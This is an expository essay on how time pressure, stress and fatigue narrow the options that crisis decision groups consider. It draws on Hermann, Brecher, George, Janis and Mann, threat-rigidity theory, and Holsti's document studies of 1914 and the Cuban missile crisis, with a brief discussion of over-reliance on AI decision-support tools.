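# Time pressure, stress and fatigue in crisis decision groups, and the range of options they consider

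## Crises, decision groups and what it means for options to narrow

An international crisis is a situation in which a government's leaders believe that something they value highly is under threat and that they have limited time to respond. The response usually falls to a small group made up of a president or prime minister, a few ministers, and advisers from the armed forces, intelligence services and foreign ministry. The International Crisis Behavior Project, a long-running academic catalogue, lists 512 crises between 1918 and 2021 and 1,131 cases of a state being involved in one.

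Since the 1960s, political scientists and psychologists have asked whether the conditions of a crisis make a group's decisions worse. The usual worry is that frightened, hurried or sleep-deprived people think of fewer options and examine them less carefully. A further question is whether an exhausted group relies too much on computer systems that offer forecasts and recommendations. Writers on these questions define several basic terms differently, including "crisis".

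### Two definitions of a crisis

Charles Hermann, a political scientist then at Princeton, complained that people used the word "crisis" for almost anything urgent, and that studies of single crises had not produced general knowledge. In Hermann's *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969), a situation is a crisis for a decision group if it threatens the group's high-priority goals, leaves little time before the situation changes, and takes the group by surprise. The definition depends on the members' perceptions because they act on their own reading of events. Hermann hypothesized that a group decides differently when all three traits are present than when only one or two are.

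He treated each trait as a scale, which gives a cube with eight corners. These are his examples, as Washington saw them:

| Threat | Time | Awareness | Type of decision | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Short | Surprise | Crisis | Attack on South Korea, 1950; Cuban missiles, 1962 |
| High | Long | Surprise | Innovative | British notice of an end to aid for Greece, 1947 |
| High | Short | Anticipated | Reflexive | Berlin blockade, 1948 |
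| High | Long | Anticipated | Deliberative | Soviet ultimatum on Berlin, 1961 |
| Low | Short | Surprise | Circumstantial | Hungarian uprising, 1956 |
| Low | Long | Surprise | Inertia | Khrushchev's fall, 1964 |
| Low | Short | Anticipated | Administrative | U-2 spy plane lost over the Soviet Union, 1960 |
| Low | Long | Anticipated | Routinized | Communist China's admission to the United Nations |

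Hermann's claims about each corner are conjecture, as he acknowledged. In a crisis, he expected the highest officials to decide on limited information, rely on analogies with earlier events, and mute their disagreements because they feel a need for consensus. When the threat is high but time is plentiful, he expected a wide search, because the danger motivates it and there is time for it. In the reflexive type, the group has anticipated the threat and probably has a plan, so he expected it to act even faster than in a crisis and consider no major alternative. A short list of options can therefore result from earlier planning as well as from panic.

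Michael Brecher of McGill University, the political scientist who inspired the crisis catalogue, defined a crisis differently. Brecher (1984), in *Système et crise en politique internationale*, sets three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient: leaders must perceive a threat to basic values, a high probability of armed conflict involving their state, and a limited time in which to respond. This definition drops surprise and adds the likelihood of war. The time condition is also looser, since Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, require only "finite time for response", which can be long.

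Brecher's war condition excludes some threats with deadlines from the category of full crises. In *Near crises in world politics*, Iakhnis and James (2019) collected 86 cases from 1918 to 2015 in which a state perceived a threat and finite time but no heightened chance of fighting. In 1950, for instance, Bulgaria decreed the deportation of its Turks within three months, which left Turkey with limited time to deal with a possible refugee emergency. This is a near crisis under Brecher's definition, but it could be a full crisis under Hermann's if the decree surprised the Turkish government.

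Conversely, Brecher counts the Berlin blockade of 1948, his worked example, and the Berlin confrontation of 1961 as crises, while Hermann's scheme excludes both because American officials had seen them coming. A finding about "crises" from one tradition may therefore rest on cases that the other would have left out. The gap has since shrunk. According to *Crises in World Politics* (1982), Hermann dropped surprise as a necessary condition in a 1980 article.

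Brecher's looser time limit is probably more useful for studying fatigue. He dates the Berlin crisis from 7 June 1948 to 12 May 1949, whereas Truman's decision to send ground troops to Korea, one of Hermann's model crises, took from a Sunday evening to the following Friday morning. People can lose sleep in five days, but eleven months puts a different kind of strain on them.

### Search, evaluation and choice

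Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, reviewed the research on stress and foreign policy in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (1986), written for a volume on the medical implications of nuclear war. He divides a decision group's work into search, evaluation and choice. In search, the group obtains and shares information and finds or invents options. In evaluation, it judges those options against its goals and values, estimating what each would lead to. In choice, it commits to one of them.

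Advisers take part at every stage. During search, they and their departments supply information and propose actions. Some proposals are existing contingency plans, and George warns that the less time officials have to adapt such a plan, the more likely they are to apply it mechanically to a situation it does not fit. During evaluation, advisers from different departments defend different interests, so their arguments can bring out a value the leader had overlooked. Secrecy weakens this check because fewer outsiders examine a department's preferred plan.

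The choice formally belongs to the leader, but advisers affect it too. Adlai Stevenson noticed that President Lyndon Johnson grew uneasy after a decision unless at least one adviser backed it fully. George thinks there is a general risk that a leader who cannot work out which option is best will settle for the one that the people around him will approve. An adviser can therefore sway a decision without contributing any facts or options.

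A group goes through the same decision cycle many times in one crisis. Brecher described the cycle in a 1979 article reprinted in Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008). A threatening event makes leaders want information, they consult, a decision-making body weighs the alternatives and picks one, and the result changes the situation they face next. In a long crisis, the people carrying out the later rounds are more tired.

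### Time pressure, stress and fatigue

Time pressure is the belief that a decision must be made before there is time to compare the options carefully. It depends on how long the problem takes to work through as well as on the time available. In an example from Brecher's article in Boin's volume, a group with 48 hours is comfortable if the problem takes 24 hours but not if it takes 96.

Stress is the anxiety or fear a person feels on perceiving a severe threat to something they value. George insists on the word "perceiving" because threat depends on how someone appraises the situation, so two people reading the same cable may feel very different amounts of stress. Fatigue is reduced capacity after long work or lost sleep. George lists it separately from threat, surprise and short time, as something a prolonged confrontation imposes on leaders and their staffs.

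Time pressure, stress and fatigue can each occur alone. When the U-2 went missing in 1960, the American officials who met about it had to put out a cover story at once, but they were not especially alarmed. The 1961 ultimatum on Berlin frightened American leaders but gave them six months to respond. An official who has sat up three nights with a sick child is tired at work even on a quiet day.

In a real crisis, time pressure, stress and fatigue tend to occur together and affect one another. George describes how President Truman, on hearing that China had entered the Korean War, impulsively blamed his Republican opponents before settling down to deal with the news. A defensive first reaction like that need not damage the decision if the person has time to get past it, but without that time the same fear may do more harm. By the second week of a confrontation, the participants are probably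 afraid, hurried and exhausted all at once, so a historian who finds a poor decision cannot easily tell which condition caused it.

### Three ways for options to narrow

"The options narrowed" can mean three things. Suppose a neighbouring state seizes a small island, and on the first day the cabinet's advisers propose six responses: a protest, arbitration, sanctions, a blockade, a landing and an air strike.

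- **Fewer options proposed.** When the cabinet meets again on the fifth day, the advisers bring only the blockade and the air strike.
- **Fewer options seriously compared.** All six are still on the paper, but the cabinet discusses the costs and likely results of two and passes over the rest.
- **A growing belief that one has no choice.** The cabinet works through all six with care, and the prime minister still concludes that the neighbour has left the country no alternative to force.

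A group can feel trapped with a long list of options in front of it, or ignore four options out of six without feeling trapped. George separates the feeling in his summary of the effects of acute stress. He lists a narrower range of perceived alternatives under impaired attention. He lists the belief that one's own options are few, and that the other side has the power to prevent disaster, under shifting the burden to the opponent. Brecher likewise treats the search for and evaluation of alternatives as one question and the range that leaders think is available as another.

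The three also require different evidence. Minutes and option papers can show what advisers proposed. Establishing what the group compared requires a record of the discussion, while a belief in having no choice appears in letters, speeches and diaries. A shorter list isn't bad in itself, since choosing means discarding options, but George worries that under acute stress the remaining option may not be the best one.

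### The inverted-U curve

The best-known general claim about stress and performance has the shape of an upside-down U. With very little stress people do a task indifferently. As stress rises they do it better, up to a threshold, and beyond that they do it worse. Applied to a crisis, moderate alarm makes leaders more attentive, so that they look harder for information and weigh it more evenly, while severe alarm makes them rigid and short-sighted. George accepts this as the general finding of the research, and then explains why it is of limited practical value:

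- The shape of the curve differs from one person to another.
- For the same person, the threshold differs from task to task.
- For the same person on the same task, it shifts with circumstances from one occasion to the next.
- Working in a group changes the curve again, in ways that depend on the group's membership, norms and leadership.

George also points out, quoting an earlier review he wrote with Ole Holsti, that most subjects in the experiments behind the curve were students, that few of the tasks resembled a policymaker's, and that many experimenters tested people alone. Outside the laboratory, there is hardly any way to tell where a leader is on the curve. Brecher's colleagues found in several detailed case studies that decision-making held up well or even improved, but they had no direct measure of each leader's stress, so they could not easily tell moderate from acute stress.

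That makes the claim nearly unfalsifiable when applied to a past crisis, because a researcher can infer moderate stress from a good performance and severe stress from a bad one. To test the curve, the researcher has to measure stress independently of performance.

The curve also leaves out how long stress lasts, although George writes that stress does harm beyond a certain "magnitude and duration". It plots only intensity, so a group under steady, tolerable pressure for two weeks would stay at the same point, however little its members had slept.

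George says near the start of the review that he will not cover sleep deprivation, or the drugs that leaders take during long crises, because those subjects need specialised knowledge he lacked. No title in his reference list mentions sleep. At the end he still recommends better medical support for leaders, including advice on overwork, sleeping pills and amphetamines. The omission fits the way the two fields developed. Crisis researchers wrote about fear and deadlines, sleep researchers kept volunteers awake in laboratories, and the two groups had little to do with each other.

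### The argument to be tested

An argument about machine advisers runs straight across that gap. In steps, it goes like this:

1. A long crisis tires the people who manage it.
2. Tired people search for fewer options and check claims less.
3. A machine does not tire.
4. So the machine's weight in the group's judgment, relative to that of the human members, rises as the crisis goes on.

The first step is hard to dispute. The claim about search and checking needs evidence on fatigue, but it is easy to substitute evidence on time pressure. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of AI in emergency medical services, cites experiments in which people who had little time to observe before dealing with an AI system relied more on its suggestions. People who had enough time to think after receiving the advice followed it less blindly. These findings concern time pressure, and they may or may not apply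 to someone who has plenty of time but has been awake for thirty hours.

Software does not tire, so it runs the same way on the fifth night of a crisis as on the first. But its data may be out of date by then, and its output can be consistent but wrong.

The conclusion does not follow from the other steps alone. An exhausted minister might ignore the AI system along with everything else, or fall back on a trusted colleague or an old plan. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) notes that AI may be most useful where urgency and too much data limit human performance, but also that high pressure, unreliable information and hard moral choices make AI systems difficult to trust. Even if decision-makers do give the system's advice more weight, the harm comes when that advice is wrong and nobody notices.

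The effect of a decision-support system on the range of options also depends on where in the process it is used. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), military systems can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action, so they can contribute to both search and evaluation alongside human advisers. If a system gives eight ranked options to a tired group that would have thought of three, it widens the range of proposals. But if the group reads only the top option, the system also reduces the number they compare.

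## Janis and Mann's theory of decisions under stress

The inverted-U curve shows how performance changes with stress, but not what people do differently as stress rises. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, and Leon Mann, an Australian psychologist, offered an explanation in their book *Decision Making* (1977). Brecher based his model of crisis behaviour on their explanation, and George drew on it to describe how leaders cope.

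Janis and Mann call their theory a conflict model because it starts with a conflict within one person, who wants both to take a course of action and to reject it. According to Tait's *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (1986), they assume that stress grows with the number and importance of the goals the person expects to leave unfulfilled, and with the person's commitment to their current course. For example, a prime minister who has sworn in public never to negotiate will find a proposal for talks more stressful than one who has promised nothing.

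### Four questions and five patterns

In the model, the decision maker answers four questions in a fixed order. A "no" ends the sequence and produces a particular way of coping. A "maybe" counts as a "yes" and leads to the next question.

1. **Are the risks serious if I don't change?** If not, the decider carries on as before and looks at no alternatives. Janis and Mann call this unconflicted adherence.
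2. **Are the risks serious if I do change?** If not, the decider takes up the most obvious new course without examining it or its rivals closely. This is unconflicted change.
3. **Is it realistic to hope for a better solution?** If not, the decider avoids whatever brings the danger to mind. This is defensive avoidance.
4. **Is there enough time to search and deliberate?** If not, the decider scans the obvious options in a panic and grabs the first that seems to offer an escape, which is hypervigilance. If there is enough time, the result is vigilance, a thorough search followed by a careful comparison.

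Janis and Mann regard every pattern except vigilance as defective, although carrying on as before is sensible enough when nothing is wrong.

People who stop at either of the first two questions feel little stress. Those who reach the end with both hope and time feel a moderate amount, and those who lose hope or run out of time feel the most, so stress does not rise in the order of the questions. This is how the model produces an inverted U. It also means that people under high stress can fail in two different ways, by avoiding the problem or by rushing at it.

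Janis and Mann use "hope" narrowly, to mean the belief that one may still find a better option than the least objectionable one already known. A general can be sure of winning a war and still have no hope in this sense.

### The seven criteria of vigilance

In Janis and Mann's definition, which Tait quotes in full, a vigilant decision-maker does seven things as far as ability allows:

1. looks for a wide range of options;
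2. surveys the goals and values that the choice affects;
3. weighs the known costs, risks and benefits of each option;
4. searches hard for new information that would help to judge the options;
5. takes proper account of new information and expert judgement, including when it is unwelcome;
6. goes back over all the known options before the final choice, including any that seemed unacceptable at first;
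7. plans in detail how to carry out the choice, with contingency plans for the known risks.

Criterion 1 concerns how many options people propose. Criteria 3 and 6 concern how many they seriously compare, and only criterion 6 involves reconsidering discarded options. Criteria 4 and 5 concern scrutiny. The list does not include the belief that one has no choice. The nearest equivalent in the theory is the loss of hope at the third question, which is a cause of poor search, whereas George lists the belief that one has no choice among the effects of stress.

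Janis and Mann suggest rating a group on each criterion, using a scale such as zero to ten, to show how vigilant it is. Researchers later scored governments' handling of past crises against these criteria.

Because of the proviso about ability, a committee that has hardly slept may count as vigilant if it does everything it is still capable of, even if it finds three options where a rested committee would have found six. None of the four questions concerns sleep, though exhaustion could affect the answers indirectly, by making people less hopeful of finding a better option or by slowing them down so that the same deadline leaves too little time. But the model has no separate category for a group that is hopeful and has enough time but is too tired to think well.

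### Procrastination, passing the decision on, and bolstering

Defensive avoidance takes three forms, two of which are procrastination and shifting responsibility. A leader who procrastinates uses the fact that no decision is needed yet as a reason to put the problem out of mind. George points out that this wastes time the leader could have used to gather information and make contingency plans. A leader can also shift responsibility to someone else, such as an ally or a military commander. The range of options considered then depends on whoever receives the problem.

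Bolstering is the form of defensive avoidance that ends in a choice. According to George, people resort to it when a decision is difficult, when it threatens a great loss, or when a deadline or outside pressure rules out delay. The decider exaggerates the good consequences of one option and plays down the bad ones, and does the reverse for the other options. Suppose a minister privately rates a blockade at five out of ten, talks at four and an air strike at three. An hour later the ratings are eight, two and one, although no new report has arrived. The choice now feels easy, and although all three options are still on the list, the minister is no longer really comparing them.

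Bolstering can look like honest persuasion, since someone who hears a good argument also rates one option higher and another lower. The difference is whether any new information or argument justified the change.

Bolstering can also determine which option people choose if it starts before they commit themselves. Cognitive dissonance theory, which explains how people reduce the discomfort of inconsistent beliefs, predicts that they talk up an option after committing themselves to it. Bolstering at that point would do little damage to the choice itself. But Tait cites an experiment by Mann, Janis and a colleague, published in 1969, in which people began to bolster before they had committed themselves.

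George adds two ways in which bolstering makes things worse. A leader who wants the discomfort to stop may decide sooner than necessary, without waiting for information that was on its way. Advisers who flatter the leader, or who are just as stressed, may supply further reasons for the favoured option.

### A committee on its sixth day

Suppose a neighbouring state's troops have occupied a port, and a committee is meeting about it for the sixth day. The government has only protested so far, and the committee is now choosing among an air strike, a blockade and talks. Continuing to protest is risky because the troops are digging in. Each of the alternatives is risky too, since a strike could start a wider war, a blockade could sink a neutral ship, and talks could look like acceptance of the occupation. The answer to the first two questions is yes.

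A mediator is sounding out the other side about a joint withdrawal, so the members think a better option may emerge. Enemy reinforcements will arrive in four days, and the staff need two days to work through the plans. The committee should be vigilant because it has both hope and enough time. It asks the navy how it would handle a neutral ship, drafts terms for talks, and reconsiders sanctions, which it had dropped on the second day.

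In a variant of this case, only the members' hope changes. The mediator reports failure, and they conclude that they will find nothing better than their three options, though they still have four days. They may adjourn for three days, telling themselves that the intelligence will be clearer by then, or ask an allied council to choose. If they decide that evening, they bolster their choice. By midnight they agree that the blockade is airtight and that talks never had a chance, and they leave more than three days unused.

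In another version of the case, only the time differs. The mediator is still at work, so the members still have hope of a better option, but the reinforcements will land in eight hours and the staff still need two days. The members swing back and forth between the strike and talks. Then the air force chief says that the aircraft are ready, and they approve the strike because they can do it at once.

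If the committee loses both hope and time, it stops at the question about hope, which comes first, so the model predicts bolstering rather than panic. This agrees with George's remark that people bolster when a strict deadline forces a choice.

These failures call for different remedies. Two more days would help the committee that ran out of time. The committee that lost hope already had days to spare, so more time would not help it, but a credible new proposal might.

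### Groupthink as shared relief

The conflict model describes how one person thinks, but groups usually make crisis decisions. Janis had already written about groups in 1972, and his idea of groupthink fills part of this gap. In *Groupthink*, he uses the word for what happens when a close-knit group wants agreement so much that it stops appraising the alternatives realistically. He based the idea on American failures, including the Bay of Pigs (the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles), the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor and the escalation in Vietnam.

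In Janis's account, groupthink is a way for members to relieve stress together. They share responsibility for a decision that could go badly wrong, and they worry about making a mistake or doing something immoral. Agreement reassures them because each member takes the others' confidence as evidence that the plan is sound. Open disagreement would bring the worry back, so they avoid it, often without noticing. Janis thinks that members of a close group are less afraid that the others will punish them for dissent, but feel a stronger inner reluctance to spoil the group's unity.

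Janis lists eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe that the group is invulnerable, explain away warnings, assume that their cause is moral, and hold crude stereotypes of the enemy. They put pressure on doubters, censor themselves, take silence for agreement, and sometimes act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader. Several of these symptoms soothe members. For instance, feeling invulnerable reduces anxiety about risk, and believing the group is moral reduces guilt.

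At the Bay of Pigs meetings the adviser Arthur Schlesinger kept largely silent, though he had objected strongly in a memorandum. Kennedy knew of his doubts but did not call on him when asking each member to vote. Schlesinger later described "a curious atmosphere of assumed consensus", but Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defence held widely differing assumptions about the plan.

Janis expects such a group to discuss only a few courses of action, often two, without first surveying the alternatives. It doesn't reconsider the favoured plan when new risks appear, or look for ways to make a rejected one workable. It seldom consults experts, ignores awkward facts and makes no contingency plans. These faults are failures to meet the seven criteria, except the one on surveying goals.

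Groupthink also resembles the conflict model in its causes. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, Janis thought one condition that would provoke groupthink was a threat of loss combined with little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's. Whether there is hope of a better solution is also the model's third question, here faced by a whole group, so groupthink looks like bolstering that members do for one another.

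Stress can also make a group more cohesive. George reports that people who had watched President Johnson's Vietnam advisers saw them become like an embattled combat unit, united against critics. But Janis points out that almost the same people who had approved the Bay of Pigs plan handled the Cuban missile crisis well the following year, after Kennedy changed their procedures. The missile crisis was far more dangerous, so stress alone can't explain the difference.

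### Threat rigidity as a rival explanation

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton put forward a different explanation in 1981. According to Psych Safety's summary of *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, they argued that a threat to the vital interests of a person, group or organisation has two effects. Attention narrows, so information arrives through fewer channels, and control becomes concentrated among fewer, more senior people. Both effects push people towards the response they have practised most. The idea that threat centralises control was already familiar, and Driskell and Salas count it among the most frequently cited propositions in research on organisations. Staw and his colleagues based their argument on earlier studies and ran no new experiment.

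They made an exception that later writers often leave out. A group becomes more cohesive if it blames the threat on something outside and expects to win. If it blames its own failings, or expects to lose, they predict that cohesion will fall, members will start to dissent, and the leader will lose some control.

Janis's theories and threat rigidity both predict that groups will consider few options, but they differ on several points, including the cause. Janis attributes the narrowing to group cohesion, while Staw and his colleagues attribute it to the threat. They noted that every case Janis had used involved an external threat, so the threat may have produced both the cohesion and the poor decisions. If they are right, a committee of strangers should narrow its options under threat almost as much as a committee of old friends.

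The three theories also differ on which option survives. Under threat rigidity, a group keeps to the familiar option, such as an existing war plan. In groupthink, it chooses whatever the leader or the majority already prefers, which may be quite new. A hypervigilant group takes whatever promises the quickest relief. In the invented case of the port, the members might choose the blockade because the navy rehearses it every year, because the prime minister likes it, or because the ships are already at sea, and a record of the outcome alone would not show which.

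The clearest test of the two theories would be a group that believes none of its options will work and that it will find no others. Janis and Mann would expect the group to avoid the problem, perhaps by agreeing on one option and exaggerating its merits. Staw and his colleagues would expect quarrels and open dissent, which could lead the group to reconsider options it had discarded. The predictions differ only if the group holds both beliefs, because a group with no hope of finding a better plan may still expect the leader's plan to succeed.

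Janis and Mann also expect moderate stress to improve the search, a prediction that threat rigidity theory seems to lack. George's review gives this prediction some support. He writes that under stress the search for information within an organisation tends to widen, unless time is very short or crises come one after another.

Experiments have not settled the matter. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) varied cohesion by giving groups labels, and varied threat by putting members' self-esteem at risk. They produced the poor decisions that Janis associated with groupthink. But cohesion and threat had separate effects on the symptoms members reported, whereas they should have reinforced each other if groupthink required both. The threat was also only of embarrassment, which is much milder than the threat of war. Staw and his colleagues cited an earlier experiment in which greater cohesion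 had not harmed decisions. In defence of Janis, *Anxiety and defective decision making* argues that anxiety triggers premature agreement, but it draws on existing research and adds no new test.

DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of work on threat rigidity in *Old Habits Die Hard* and found that researchers often invoke the theory without keeping to its assumptions. It remains unclear which threats make people rigid and under what conditions. Rigidity is also not always a fault. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) complain that the term has become pejorative, even though its inventors thought the response could be useful. If a committee has met the same kind of threat before, the practised answer may well be the right one.

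### How well the model has stood up

Janis and Mann based their model largely on research into how people react to warnings of disasters such as floods, tornadoes, air raids and serious illness. They then extended it to any decision in which someone fears losing something important. They admitted that nobody had yet run a decisive experiment on it. They also warned that laboratory decisions rarely matter enough to cause real stress, which makes such an experiment hard to design.

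Some parts of Janis and Mann's model had more evidence behind them than others. Two years before their book appeared, Shapiro and Gilbert (1975) reviewed more than a hundred studies for the US Defense Department. They judged it well supported that people consider fewer alternatives when they feel more pressed for time, but unresolved at what point stress turns from helpful to harmful. Two sound studies were enough to meet their standard if the finding seemed "intuitively applicable" to real decisions, which was not a demanding test. Giora Keinan later tested in a laboratory whether people under threat choose before they have looked at every option.

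Tait (1986) tried to test the curve outside the laboratory by questioning executives at 263 medium-sized manufacturing companies that had recently opened or expanded a plant or were planning to. The executives answered questions about how stressful the decision was and how they had made it. Of four measures of vigilance, only the number of alternatives considered rose and then fell as stress increased, and that pattern was weak enough to be due to chance (p < .08). Two other measures rose with stress, and the fourth was unrelated to it. Stress also had no curved relationship with decision quality.

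This is weak evidence against the model. Choosing a factory site is probably much less frightening than a military crisis, so most of the executives may have been on the rising side of the curve. Still, the only hint of a curve was in the number of options.

The role of hope, which is central to the model, has been tested less. In a Yale experiment, *Coping with serious threat*, people watched a film about nuclear war, and half of them then received a message meant to make them hopeful that it could be averted. The message didn't make them more hopeful, so the experiment could not show whether hope leads to vigilance. Better evidence comes from *Coping with stressful decisions*, in which people described a romantic decision and a decision about their education, and reported three weeks later how they had dealt with them. Their confidence in their ability to cope influenced how they dealt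 with the decisions. That confidence is close to hope in Janis and Mann's sense, but not the same, and the decisions were private.

### Sawatzky's charge of circularity

Noel Sawatzky, a US Navy officer and intelligence adviser, makes a more basic objection in *Understanding the Impact of Emotional Stress on Crisis Decision Making* (2022), arguing that the model is circular. Janis and Mann derive leaders' stress from the process of deliberating, then use that stress to explain how leaders deliberate.

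A historian who applies the model to the invented committee ends up reasoning in a circle. She reads in the minutes of the sixth day that the members praised the blockade and dismissed talks, and infers that they were under severe stress and had lost hope. She then explains the praise as bolstering, caused by that stress and loss of hope. As with the inverted U, no record of a past meeting could prove the theory wrong.

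Tait had raised a related doubt about one of the supporting experiments. Mann, Janis and their colleague made students choose between a nasty taste and a loud noise. The students' heart rates peaked as they announced their choice and fell once they learned that they would not have to go through with it. Janis and Mann concluded that having to decide is stressful. Tait answered that the prospect of the taste or the noise could have caused the stress instead. The same problem arises in a crisis, where a missile is frightening whether or not one has to decide how to respond.

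Sawatzky proposes gauging stress independently, from leaders' cognitive complexity. A common measure of cognitive complexity is integrative complexity, which researchers can score from almost any speech, letter or transcript. UBC's *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research* divides it into differentiation, which is seeing more than one dimension of an issue, and integration, which is seeing how those dimensions are connected. The score depends on the structure of what people say, not its content. A minister who says "only a blockade will stop them" shows neither. One who says that a blockade would slow the enemy but anger neutral states shows differentiation. Adding that the neutrals' anger could be turned into pressure for talks shows integration.

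The researcher treats a fall in complexity as a sign of severe stress and examines the record of the meetings separately to see how the group coped, so the theory can be tested. The model gains support if the scores drop and the committee then starts to bolster, but bolstering while the scores hold steady counts against it. Sawatzky used the measure to study American leaders in two crises of the early Cold War, and reformulated the model around it.

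There is some evidence that complexity falls with stress. Walker and Watson (1994), in *Integrative Complexity and British Decisions during the Munich and Polish Crises*, scored samples of Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain's statements to his cabinet, along with British messages to Germany, from ten episodes in 1938 and 1939. In the cabinet discussions, low complexity was associated with high stress. But *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that American leaders maintained moderate complexity through even the most dangerous moments. Either they were less stressed than one would suppose, or some people can think in complex ways even when badly frightened.

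The second possibility is real, because leaders differ in how much stress affects them, as Came notes in *Complexity and crisis*, a study of George W. Bush. Researchers can allow for this by comparing each leader's scores with the same leader's scores in calmer times. The audience is harder to allow for. In 1941 Japanese leaders made more complex statements when presenting policies to the Emperor for approval than when working them out among themselves. A change in the type of meeting could therefore be mistaken for a change in stress.

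The new measure may also bring back some of the circularity. Morrison (2023), in a presentation on complexity and international crises, associates high complexity with the search for information, which is one of the seven criteria of vigilance. A minister who compares three options aloud will also tend to score high on complexity. If the researcher uses the same minutes to score both complexity and vigilance, the supposed cause and its effect are measured partly from the same words. Private letters or diaries from before the meeting would be a safer source for the stress score.

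Even then, a lower complexity score by the sixth day could reflect fear, lack of sleep or both, because tired people may well speak more simply than rested ones. To separate the two causes, a researcher would also need to know how much each committee member had slept.

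## What the documents of 1914 and 1962 show

In the 1960s, political scientists at Stanford tried to measure what leaders had believed during a crisis by counting statements in the papers those leaders left behind. They began with the summer of 1914 because the governments had since published large collections of telegrams, memoranda and minutes. On 28 June, an assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later, and by 4 August Germany, Russia, France and Britain were also at war.

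Ole Holsti, who later wrote a review of stress research with George, belonged to this group. In *The 1914 Case*, Holsti (1965) asked whether rising stress changed how leaders thought about time, saw their own and other governments' options, and communicated.

### From telegrams to numbers

Holsti used the official document collections of Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia. Coders marked statements in which an official treated time as a factor in a decision, and statements about the alternatives open to a government. A statement that a reply had to go out by noon would count as the first kind, and a statement that the country had no choice but to mobilise would count as the second. Inter-coder reliability was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement, so coders mostly classified passages the same way. They could agree on what an official had written without knowing whether he meant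 it.

Holsti divided the 1914 crisis into twelve periods with roughly equal amounts of documentation. Officials wrote far more in the last week, so a raw daily count of remarks about time would have risen even if nobody had become more concerned about it.

He then compared the periods from 27 June to 28 July with those from 29 July to 4 August, using the Mann-Whitney U, a rank test. The test pairs every late period with every early one and counts the pairs in which officials mentioned time less often in the late period. That count is U, and a small U is evidence that mentions of time rose. If seven of the twelve periods were early and five were late, there would be 35 pairs. If the order were random, U would average 17.5 and would be zero once in 792 orderings.

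The test treats the periods as independent, but much of what officials wrote on 30 July was a reply to what others had written on 29 July. It would also detect anything else that rose in the last week, so it can show when a change happened but not that stress caused it.

### Shorter deadlines and more messages

Holsti predicted that as stress rose, leaders would pay more attention to time and think more about the immediate future than the distant one. *Time Pressure and War Initiation* (Paul, 1995) reports that he found strong evidence of growing attention to time in both 1914 and 1962, and a shift of concern towards the near future. He concluded that time pressure was probably the "most pernicious attribute of a crisis".

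The papers from 1914 show the change clearly. Early on, a senior British diplomat expected the crisis to pass. As late as 28 July, the German emperor, Kaiser Wilhelm II, thought every reason for war had gone. A day later, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned that if Britain had to intervene, it would have to decide very rapidly.

Some of the urgency had little basis. Holsti points out that no power in 1914 could cripple another with a sudden blow, yet in the final week of the crisis leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could and would. The Kaiser worried that Russian torpedo boats could close the straits leading out of the Baltic within sixteen hours.

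Russia had partly caused this alarm through an oversight. On 25 July Tsar Nicholas II approved a plan to mobilise four military districts and the Black Sea fleet, and added "and Baltic" by hand. None of his ministers pointed out that mobilising the Baltic fleet was a hostile act towards Germany. They clearly failed to scrutinise the decision, but this was four days before Holsti's late period began.

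Not all remarks about time were about deadlines, either. The Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, thought that his country's chances had been good in 1912–13 but that war was now a sheer gamble. Paul calls this worry intermediate time pressure, meaning the belief that a military opportunity is slipping away, and thinks it can last for up to about three years. It gives leaders a reason to fight soon, but they may still have weeks to compare options. A count that includes both kinds of remark will therefore overstate how rushed the deliberations were.

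Holsti also expected stress to overload communication channels and push leaders towards improvised ones. The volume of communication rose, since his later periods contain about as much written material as the earlier ones in far fewer days. The Kaiser and the Tsar also telegraphed each other directly. But Holsti acknowledged that he had not settled how to define overload, and higher volume doesn't necessarily mean the channels were overloaded.

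### Seeing oneself as bound and the enemy as free

Holsti predicted that leaders would see fewer alternatives for themselves and their allies than for their adversaries, and that this contrast would grow as stress rose. Many of the statements he quotes fit this pattern. The Kaiser thought Britain could calm everything at once by telling Russia and France that it would not help them. Grey thought mediation could start as soon as Germany would "press the button". An official whose paper is in the German collection wrote that Austria-Hungary had to either enforce its demands or give up being a great power.

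Leaders who believe they have no alternative will feel less responsible for what happens, because people generally hold themselves responsible for an outcome only if they think they could have acted differently. If they also believe that the enemy could stop the war at will, they blame the enemy for not doing so. When the Tsar telegraphed that he would probably be forced to take measures leading to war, the Kaiser noted, "Thus he takes the responsibility upon himself." He later told the Tsar that the blame for the disaster would "not be laid at my door", and that the Tsar could still avert it.

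A leader who thinks that only the other side can prevent a war has little reason to search for options of his own, including concessions. When both sides think this, each waits for a move that the other doesn't believe it can make, and then takes the lack of one as proof of hostility. This resembles what Janis and Mann call shifting responsibility, except that the leader shifts it to the enemy.

Even at the height of the crisis, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, still saw an option and accepted that Germany would share the blame for rejecting it. On 30 July he urged Vienna to accept mediation and warned that the responsibility for refusing would be very heavy, "both for Austria and for us". But Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, undercut this effort by telegraphing Vienna to stand firm and mobilise.

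### October 1962

In *Crisis, escalation, war*, Holsti (1972) examined the Cuban missile crisis under the same headings of time pressure, policy options and communication. Attention to time increased in that crisis too, but American leaders came to consider more options than they had started with.

An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on Sunday 14 October, and intelligence specialists estimated that the missiles would be ready to fire in about ten days. According to George's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, one of President Kennedy's first decisions was to use the time available and not let anyone hurry him. On Tuesday almost everyone, including Kennedy, leaned towards an air strike, and for a moment the only alternative seemed to be doing nothing. Kennedy was careful not to influence his advisers, and encouraged them to think of other possibilities. One of them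 briefly mentioned a blockade on Tuesday, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, developed the idea on Wednesday.

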